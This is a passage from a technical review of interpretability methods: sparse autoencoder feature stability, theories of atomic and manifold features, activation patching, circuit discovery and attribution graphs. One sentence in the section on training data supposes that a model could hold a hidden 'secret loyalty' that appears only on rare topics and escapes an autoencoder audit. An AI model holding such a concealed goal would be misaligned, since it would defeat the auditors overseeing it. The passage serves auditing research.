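Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They compared decoder columns, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5 per cent. They then repeated the comparison for other designs, all with 16,384 latents.

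| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The L1 design was the most reproducible but reconstructed activations least well. Lowering L0 also made TopK SAEs more reproducible, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that it could make the latents worse. Different seeds can lead to the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a latent is right.

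Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds can expose a failure that label scores may miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the latents that were stable across seeds disappeared.

The unstable latents also mattered less to the model's output. Their labels more often described surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, possibly because a region with few dimensions can be divided in many equally good ways. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane and 80 did not. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 only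 about a quarter of the time.

### Making dictionaries more stable

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. They had more success pooling the latents from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

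Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, removes it and searches for the best sparse code for each activation vector separately. The search uses an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the latents' activations. To correct this, ConSDL keeps the selected latents and recalculates their activations without the penalty. Another loss term discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

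Without the shrinkage correction or the further term, about 9,800 of the 12,288 latents trained on Pythia 160M were dead, and matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.29. With the correction, none were dead and the similarity rose to 0.84.

Across two language models and two vision models, ConSDL's decoder columns were 17.6 per cent more consistent between seeds than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9 per cent more consistent than the best competitor. Its latents fired 13.3 per cent more consistently than the best competitor's. Probes using ConSDL's latents did about as well as those using ordinary latents, so greater consistency did not make them better detectors. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and all four models were small.

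Consistent latents may represent different concepts from those that other methods find. In Pythia, an ordinary SAE had one latent for baseball, while ConSDL had several for things such as team names, pitching and field positions.

### Training text, model and layer

An SAE that reconstructs activations well may still have latents that would change with more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's. But in BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched ones in the reference, and at 50 million tokens only 29 per cent did.

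The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on randomly sampled activations with training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The varied samples produced latents with better label scores in 79 per cent of comparisons, but random samples gave better reconstructions because they preserved how often each kind of activation occurs. Training text can also differ from what the language model normally processes. FaithfulSAE, a 2025 method described by Gerasimov and colleagues, trains on text that the model itself generates, and its developers report that this makes latents more stable across seeds.

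SAEs are particularly likely to miss rare concepts. Training adjusts latents only to reduce the loss on the activations it processes, so if the text never mentions a concept, nothing pushes the SAE to form a latent for it, however well the language model has learned it. A concept that appears on one token in ten million would occur only about 50 times in 500 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. A dictionary could also miss a model's secret loyalty that shows up only on certain topics, if those topics are rare in the SAE's training text.

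Chat models raise a similar issue, because training a base model on conversations changes its activations, and ordinary web text contains few of the requests and refusals that a chat model handles. This may be why training the autoencoders further on chat data partly closed their gap with linear probes in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

The layer determines which concepts are available at a given token, because information can move between tokens, as it did in the first-letter experiment. It also affects how reproducible the features are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents generally became more stable with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though not always in Pythia. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the early layers and the last one.

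### Checks for each choice

| Choice | Typical effect on the latents | A check to run |
|---|---|---|
| L0 too low | Latents mix features that tend to occur together, and subtract ones that rarely do | Train at several L0 values and avoid those where decoder columns suddenly overlap more |
| L0 too high | Some latents are correct, while others mix features and fire too often | Test how often latents fire on labelled texts without the concept |
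| L1 penalty | Activations are too small, especially weak ones | Keep the same active latents, recalculate their strengths without the penalty and compare |
| TopK or BatchTopK | The number of active latents may not suit the token | Compare results with JumpReLU, and look for tokens that use unusually many latents |
| Matching pursuit | Can separate overlapping siblings, but may exploit accidental overlap | See whether better reconstruction comes with better detection of labelled concepts |
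| Random seed | Some latents, often rare or superficial ones, do not reappear | Retrain with other seeds and look for the particular latent of interest |
| Training text | Rare or missing concepts may have no latent | Count examples of the concept in the text, and measure reconstruction error on new examples |
| Model and layer | The concept may be absent, or stored at another token | Train a probe for it at several layers and tokens of the model under study |

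## Is there one true set of features to find?

Dictionary size, sparsity, design, training text and random seed all change an SAE's latents. There are three main ways to explain this:

- On the atomic view, the model has a definite set of features, and each SAE finds some of them and misses or mixes the rest.
- On the pragmatic view, many dictionaries describe the activations usefully, and none of them is the right one.
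- On the geometric view, some concepts occupy a plane or a curved surface in activation space. An SAE has only single directions to work with, so it breaks these concepts into pieces.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into simpler ones). The atomic view is that a canonical set exists.

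### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues turn the atomic view into a mathematical theory. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and write a model's activation for a text x as

f(x) = A z(x)

Here z(x) lists the strengths of M features, with at most K strengths above zero, and the columns of A are the features' directions. The team also assumes that different sparse lists always give clearly different activations, so that the features can in principle be recovered from the activations.

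They then ask whether a different dictionary could reproduce every activation exactly. They prove that no such dictionary can describe every text with fewer than K features. If such a dictionary has fewer than M features, it must use at least 2K of them for some texts. If it has the same M and K, it is the original dictionary with its features in a different order. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

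Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The dictionary then has as many entries as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but the description is longer.

The proof depends on a condition called richness, which requires every combination of K features to occur in some text, with strengths that vary freely. This rules out composite latents such as the earlier "blue square", which combines "blue" and "square" in a fixed ratio and so cannot reproduce a text where "blue" is stronger than "square".

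Richness fails when one concept implies another, since every text about poodles is also about dogs. Suppose "dog" has direction p and strength s, and "poodle" has direction c and strength t. Then for any number λ,

s p + t c = (s + λt) p + t (c − λp)

so c and c − λp can both serve as the direction for "poodle". Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary can still have latents that fire on the right texts, even though their directions are not unique.

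Setting λ to −1 gives the absorption solution, in which the "dog" latent's activation is s − t, or zero when the two strengths are equal. The theorem rules out absorption by assuming that the narrow concept is sometimes stronger than the broad one. The "dog" latent's activation would then have to be negative, which an SAE doesn't allow. So the result depends on how strongly models represent broad and narrow concepts relative to each other.

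Real SAEs have too few latents for every feature and only approximate the activations. The team's main theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It guarantees that a well-trained dictionary with m latents has a close match for feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts that contain the feature, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

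The guarantee can be weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. In that case, even if C were 1, a dictionary of 10,000 latents would be guaranteed to find only the 100 most common features. In the team's simulations, SAEs found many more features than this kind of guarantee covers. The theorem also requires the SAE to have the right number of active latents, K, and every feature to appear sometimes without each of the others.

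### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which is useful for finding similar texts. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of about 90 million texts.

If larger dictionaries keep the common features, many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. The team counted two latents as matching if their decoder columns had a dot product of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the Gemini latents and 69 per cent of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they fired instead gave 60 and 66 per cent. Changing only the random seed of the Gemini SAE left 13 per cent of its latents without a match, so about half of the 27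 per cent that lacked a match in the main test might have lacked one even if the SAEs were the same size.

SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both sets. Across five training sets, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. At most 15 per cent of directions from principal component analysis matched. This suggests that similarity between the training sets does not explain all the overlap, though eight of the ten pairs of sets had some texts in common.

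The most surprising prediction is that broad latents lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detected a word's first letters, a city's country or continent, and a species' place in the tree of life. On average, the best latent for each category was most accurate in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For words starting with "a", the broad latent disappeared and then came back as the dictionaries grew. The table shows how often the best "starts with A" latent in three Gemini SAEs fired on words with each opening.

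| Dictionary size | Active latents per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, which took over most of those words. But the largest SAE also had four times as many active latents. When the team gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. Too few active latents may therefore have caused most of the splitting, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that many SAEs are too sparse.

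The matching results also depend on sparsity. With 128 active latents instead of 32, the share of the 4,096 latents that had matches in all larger SAEs fell to 59 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for Nemotron. Nobody knows the true K, or number of active latents, for a real model, so someone could explain away almost any failed prediction by saying the SAE had the wrong sparsity. A fair test would have to fix the sparsity beforehand, for instance at the value where decoder columns overlap least.

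The threshold of 0.7 is far above what two random directions would reach, but two latents can pass it without representing the same concept. If "mathematics" and "algebra" have perpendicular directions, a latent halfway between them has a dot product of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for a pure "mathematics" latent.

Both models produce embeddings, and the team leaves residual streams for future work. Auditors usually study models that generate text, and features may be less stable in those models.

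### Do differing dictionaries refute a true set?

Leask and colleagues found that small SAEs are incomplete and that many latents in large ones are not atomic. The recovery principle predicts the first finding, since a small dictionary should find only the most common features.

Mixed latents are harder for the atomic view to explain in a large SAE than in a small one, because a large dictionary should separate concepts that a small one mixes. Peng and colleagues reply that an SAE forms mixed latents, which they call molecules, when it has too few latents or when too few of them can be active. One latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while their largest SAE had separate latents for these. Leask and colleagues' SAE with the "Albert Einstein" latent had 49,152 latents but only about 42 active per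 token, so it could have been too sparse.

This reply is plausible but incomplete. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but a still larger SAE might split those too. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their advice to choose a dictionary that suits the task would make sense even if there were one true set of features.

Differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds are also compatible with a true set of features, if they mostly affect rare features. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAEs, the share of latents that matched across two seeds fell from 92 per cent with 512 latents to 54 per cent with 32,768, but the number of matching latents rose from 470 to nearly 18,000. In the larger dictionaries, latents that fired on more texts were also more likely to have matches in every bigger SAE. Incomplete recovery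 of a true set would produce this pattern, with a growing number of common latents that match reliably and rarer ones that match less often.

Stability is necessary for finding a true set of features, but a stable dictionary isn't enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can share a dictionary, reconstruct activations equally well and still describe the same activation with different latents. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is then 2 times the first plus the second, or the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, up to rounding, and use two latents.

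To prevent this, Nelson and colleagues require the combined set of latents from any two descriptions to be nearly perpendicular to one another. The three directions above fail this requirement because they all lie in one plane. They also require latents to occur in varied combinations, since nobody could separate two latents that always fired together. The researchers found that their trained dictionaries approximately met the first requirement.

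An earlier analysis, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), proves full and unique recovery only for features so sparse that almost no activation contains more than one. Peng and colleagues allow many active features but assume that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary. A real SAE, with its simple encoder, may not find one even when a true set of features exists.

The pragmatic view would gain support if common latents still differed between equally accurate SAEs with enough latents and suitable sparsity. Current evidence doesn't settle this. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents cover much the same region in every run, which would also fit the geometric view that the region itself is the unit.

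### Features with more than one dimension

Days of the week are the standard example of a feature that needs more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and months in a similar way. The researchers searched for features with at least two dimensions that cannot be split into separate one-dimensional features. A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic because moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day. The researchers found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circles for such sums.

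An SAE can represent a circle by placing latents around it, each covering an arc. If the circle has radius one and the latents are evenly spaced, the SAE reconstructs a point midway between two neighbours by activating both equally. Their activations add up to 1/cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between them. This sum is 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. A penalty on the sum of the activations therefore favours more latents with narrower arcs, although the benefit soon becomes small.

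*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) used the same three dictionary sizes in its toy experiment and found that covering the circle more finely reduced loss slightly. The paper warns that an SAE might use latents this way instead of learning rarer features. If so, enlarging the dictionary could split a familiar concept into ever finer pieces while still leaving out an unusual one that an auditor needs.

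Curved concepts of this kind are called manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point, and their activations give the position on the manifold. The group has no more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. For a circle, which lies in a plane, the limit is two.
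- In shattering, different latents cover different parts and rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire in changing combinations.

The researchers trained five SAE designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond this limit, so the SAEs had mostly diluted it across many latents. For years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who read only one of these latents would miss that they jointly represent a date.

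Latents that cover different parts of a manifold may have very different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by when they fired. For each pair, they estimated whether one latent's firing made the other's more or less likely, after accounting for all the other latents. A strong link of either kind could put the pair in the same group. The method recovered known groups for temperature and colour and found a new one about measurement error in science. They consider such grouping a workaround because many latents also respond to unrelated concepts.

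### Looking for blocks instead of directions

A more direct solution is to group the decoder's directions into blocks, as *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does. The simplest version keeps the few blocks with the largest combined activations and allows individual activations to be negative. One block with two directions could represent all seven days of the week. The block would be active for any day, and the values of its two activations would identify which day.

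Rotating the two directions within the block and adjusting the numbers to match would leave the reconstruction unchanged. So if the geometric view is right, there may still be a true set of features, but its members would be planes and other small subspaces. SAEs trained with different seeds could then learn directions that span the same plane even if none of the individual directions match.

Fel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. Blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary TopK SAE. The method was likely to succeed on these data because they matched its assumptions exactly. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks also described activations more compactly than single directions, and the typical concept had two to four dimensions. That result supports the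 geometric view for images but is only weak evidence about language models.

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that an SAE with blocks may still spread a concept over several of them, because nothing in training forces it to put the concept in one block. Its method uses labelled objects in images as guidance.

### Does a model use the points between days?

Bhalla and colleagues found that moving activations gradually from one day's average to the next changed the model's outputs smoothly. This suggests that the points between the days also have meaning in the model, which a circle through seven points doesn't show by itself. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

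They fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages and moved activations around it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed more smoothly. Smooth results from a late layer may therefore reflect how the model turns activations into word probabilities, rather than how it represents days.

They also looked for something that the gaps could represent:

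- Time of day moved an activation by at most 6 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather had similar effects. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by only about a minute, while moving the same distance in another direction changed it by one to two hours.
- Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the days.
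- In ordinary web text, activations formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift that the preceding words caused.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent per day would describe those states fairly well, although its labels would not show the order of the days. But days are already discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or temperatures. The model's scores for day names also caused part of the step pattern.

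Peng and colleagues argue that curved arrangements are compatible with atomic features. They took 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini SAE and plotted only those latents' activations for all 366 dates. The plot reproduced the curved structure of the original embeddings, as did a plot of eight colour latents for colours. However, latents that divide a true manifold into arcs would produce the same plots, so this evidence fits both views.

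### Observations that would favour each view

Researchers could test which view is right by following one concept, such as years, through larger and larger dictionaries. They would need to use several random seeds and choose the sparsity level independently of the results.

If a model represents years with atomic features, such as one for each decade and one for each final digit, the latents for years should stop splitting once the dictionary is large enough. The same latents should then appear with every seed and in every larger dictionary, and changing one should affect the output in a way that matches its label.

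If years form a manifold, the latents should keep dividing into narrower ranges whose boundaries change from seed to seed, while the subspace they cover stays the same. Moving early-layer activations to positions between the points that researchers used to fit the curve should also have meaningful effects, a test that the days of the week failed.

If the pragmatic view is right, neither the latents nor their shared subspace will converge across dictionaries, even though the dictionaries reconstruct activations and predict the effects of interventions equally well. This is the hardest outcome to establish, because a better training method could always find the true set of features that earlier methods missed.

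The answer could also differ from one concept to another. A single direction is the one-dimensional case of Fel and colleagues' blocks, so a model could represent "written in French" as a direction and colour as a curved surface.

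## How do researchers trace a single circuit?

To trace a circuit, researchers find out which parts of a model influenced which others as it produced an answer. Early work used attention heads and MLP layers as the parts. Later work used latents, so researchers had to train a dictionary first.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

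1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace the activation vector at one layer and token with the one from the first run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replaced vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

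A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers "Paris" only when two heads both point to it. Patching either head alone would leave the answer at "Rome", so both would look irrelevant. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that, in idealised cases, patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions of this kind.

### The indirect-object circuit

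*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56, and the team used it to measure how well the model did the task.

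One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. To test whether the model did this, the team worked backwards from the output with a variant called path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen later component but not what it sends to other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

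The main heads they found, in the order the model uses them, were:

- Duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), which carry that signal to the last token and make later heads attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads, which attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

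The researchers also tested what each group does. For example, they calculated what a name mover head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. It includes the two types of heads that work together to continue repeated phrases, and here they provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Two other heads in the circuit lower the score of the right answer.

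Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways:

- For faithfulness, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average on the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.
- For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have similar effects if the circuit includes everything relevant. This held for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets where the results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect.
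- For minimality, they checked that every head made a difference in at least one setting. Each did, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

The circuit is therefore faithful on ordinary sentences but incomplete. When the team disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is disabled.

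The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should lead it to favour the wrong name. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

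### Automating the search

Finding these heads took many hand-designed experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and how finely to divide the model into parts. ACDC treats these parts as a network joined by edges and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with one from a prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

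Researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which people had already found by hand. But on the indirect-object task, it missed the heads that lower the right answer's score unless the threshold was very small. Its results also depended heavily on the choice of measure and replacement prompts, and people still had to work out what the remaining parts did.

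The indirect-object circuit has become a standard test for circuit-tracing methods, but it is now a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover a circuit, because the agent may already know the published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of attention heads by citing the published work.

### Latents as the parts of a circuit

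Attention heads and neurons often serve several unrelated functions, so knowing that one matters may not explain much. Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents instead in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. At each point they wrote the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, and treated both the latents and the errors as parts of the model.

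Patching every latent separately would take too many runs. The team estimated the effects using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated effect ≈ gradient × (patched activation − original activation)

Suppose a latent for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by about 0.5. Patching the latent from 0 to 4 should raise that preference by about 2. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all latents this way, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The estimates were inaccurate for some early layers, so the researchers averaged gradients at several points between the two activations.

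Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because some of the nodes were SAE errors, and each error is a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance.

The team also used a circuit to remove the gender cue from the profession classifier described earlier. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, then found a circuit of 67 latents behind its answers. They read examples for each latent and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table shows the results on a balanced test set, where a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender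 labels about half the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers removed the gender cue without using any examples of male nurses or female professors. They could not do the same with neurons, because almost none of those in the circuit were interpretable. But the task did not require a circuit, since deleting gendered words also works.

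### Transcoders

SAE latents on either side of an MLP layer are hard to connect because one influences the other through many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Researchers can use patching to show that a latent for Polish surnames activated a later latent on one text, but not whether a latent for English surnames would activate the same later latent on another text.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. If x is the input, TC(x) the prediction and z the list of latent activations, the loss is

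loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder lets researchers trace connections between latents instead of neurons. An earlier latent adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and a later latent reads the stream with its encoder direction. The dot product of the two directions gives the strength of the direct connection, which is the same for every text, while the earlier latent's activation varies.

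In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. They could also learn about some latents from the weights alone. For example, the tokens with the strongest direct connections to one latent included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it responded to Polish and similar surnames.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens circuits in which a model keeps strengthening the same concept. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier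 to read, but it may leave out steps the model takes.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use these latents to build an attribution graph, a map of what influenced what on a single prompt. They start with a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder takes over from all the MLP layers. Its predictions often differ from the original's, so they make three adjustments for the prompt they are studying:

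- They add back the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's version. These differences become error nodes.
- They freeze the attention patterns, so that each head gives every token the same weight as it did in the original run.
- They freeze the normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer by dividing it by a measure of its size, and the team keeps that divisor fixed.

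The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its only remaining non-linear steps are the thresholds that decide whether latents fire, so the direct influence of one latent on another is simple to calculate:

edge = source activation × effective weight

The effective weight between two latents is the linear effect of the source's decoder direction on the target's encoder direction. If the latents are at the same token, it includes the dot product of those directions. If they are at different tokens, the signal passes through attention heads, which transform it and scale it by the frozen attention weights. A cross-layer latent writes at several layers, so its effective weight is the sum of the contributions from each layer.

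If the source has an activation of 2 and the effective weight is 0.4, the source contributes 0.8 to the target. Suppose the target's other inputs are 0.5 and −0.3, and its threshold is 0.7. The inputs add up to 1.0, which is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 1.0. Without the source, they would add up to 0.2, and the target's activation would be 0. Removing the source would therefore lower the target's activation by 1.0, more than the 0.8 on the edge, because the edge measures the source's contribution before the threshold applies.

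The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely output tokens. Error nodes can influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where the errors come from. Because researchers freeze attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, researchers first take the absolute value of each edge and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along a path to measure its strength. If one latent provides 0.5 of a second latent's input, and the second provides 0.4 of the output's input, the path has a strength of 0.2. A node's total influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output.

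The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of this influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers then group latents with similar roles into supernodes, usually by hand. For instance, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, so the researchers treat the three latents as one supernode. Grouping makes the graph readable, but the result depends on the researchers' judgement about which differences matter.

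### Testing the graph

The graph describes the adjusted replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Researchers therefore test the graph by changing latents in the original model. They raise, reduce or reverse the activations of a group of latents over a range of layers, keep the attention patterns fixed, and let the later layers run.

Some of these tests are almost certain to confirm the graph. When researchers freeze attention and change one latent, the predicted and actual effects on the next latent follow from the same arithmetic. Effects several steps later and changes in the model's answer are more informative.

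### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

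The graph contains two main routes to the answer. In the first, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which activate latents that promote the word "Austin". In the second, "capital" latents activate latents for saying a capital, which also promote "Austin". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

They tested the routes by inhibiting one group of latents at a time:

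- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The researchers tested the middle step most directly by swapping one state's latents for another's. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the latents for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

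Replacing Texas with California produced Sacramento, which is good evidence that later layers look up the capital of whichever state the earlier ones represent. This should not have happened if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The swap is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on the state lookup rather than a memorised link, because the researchers pushed latents to negative multiples of their normal values. They also chose this example from their successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

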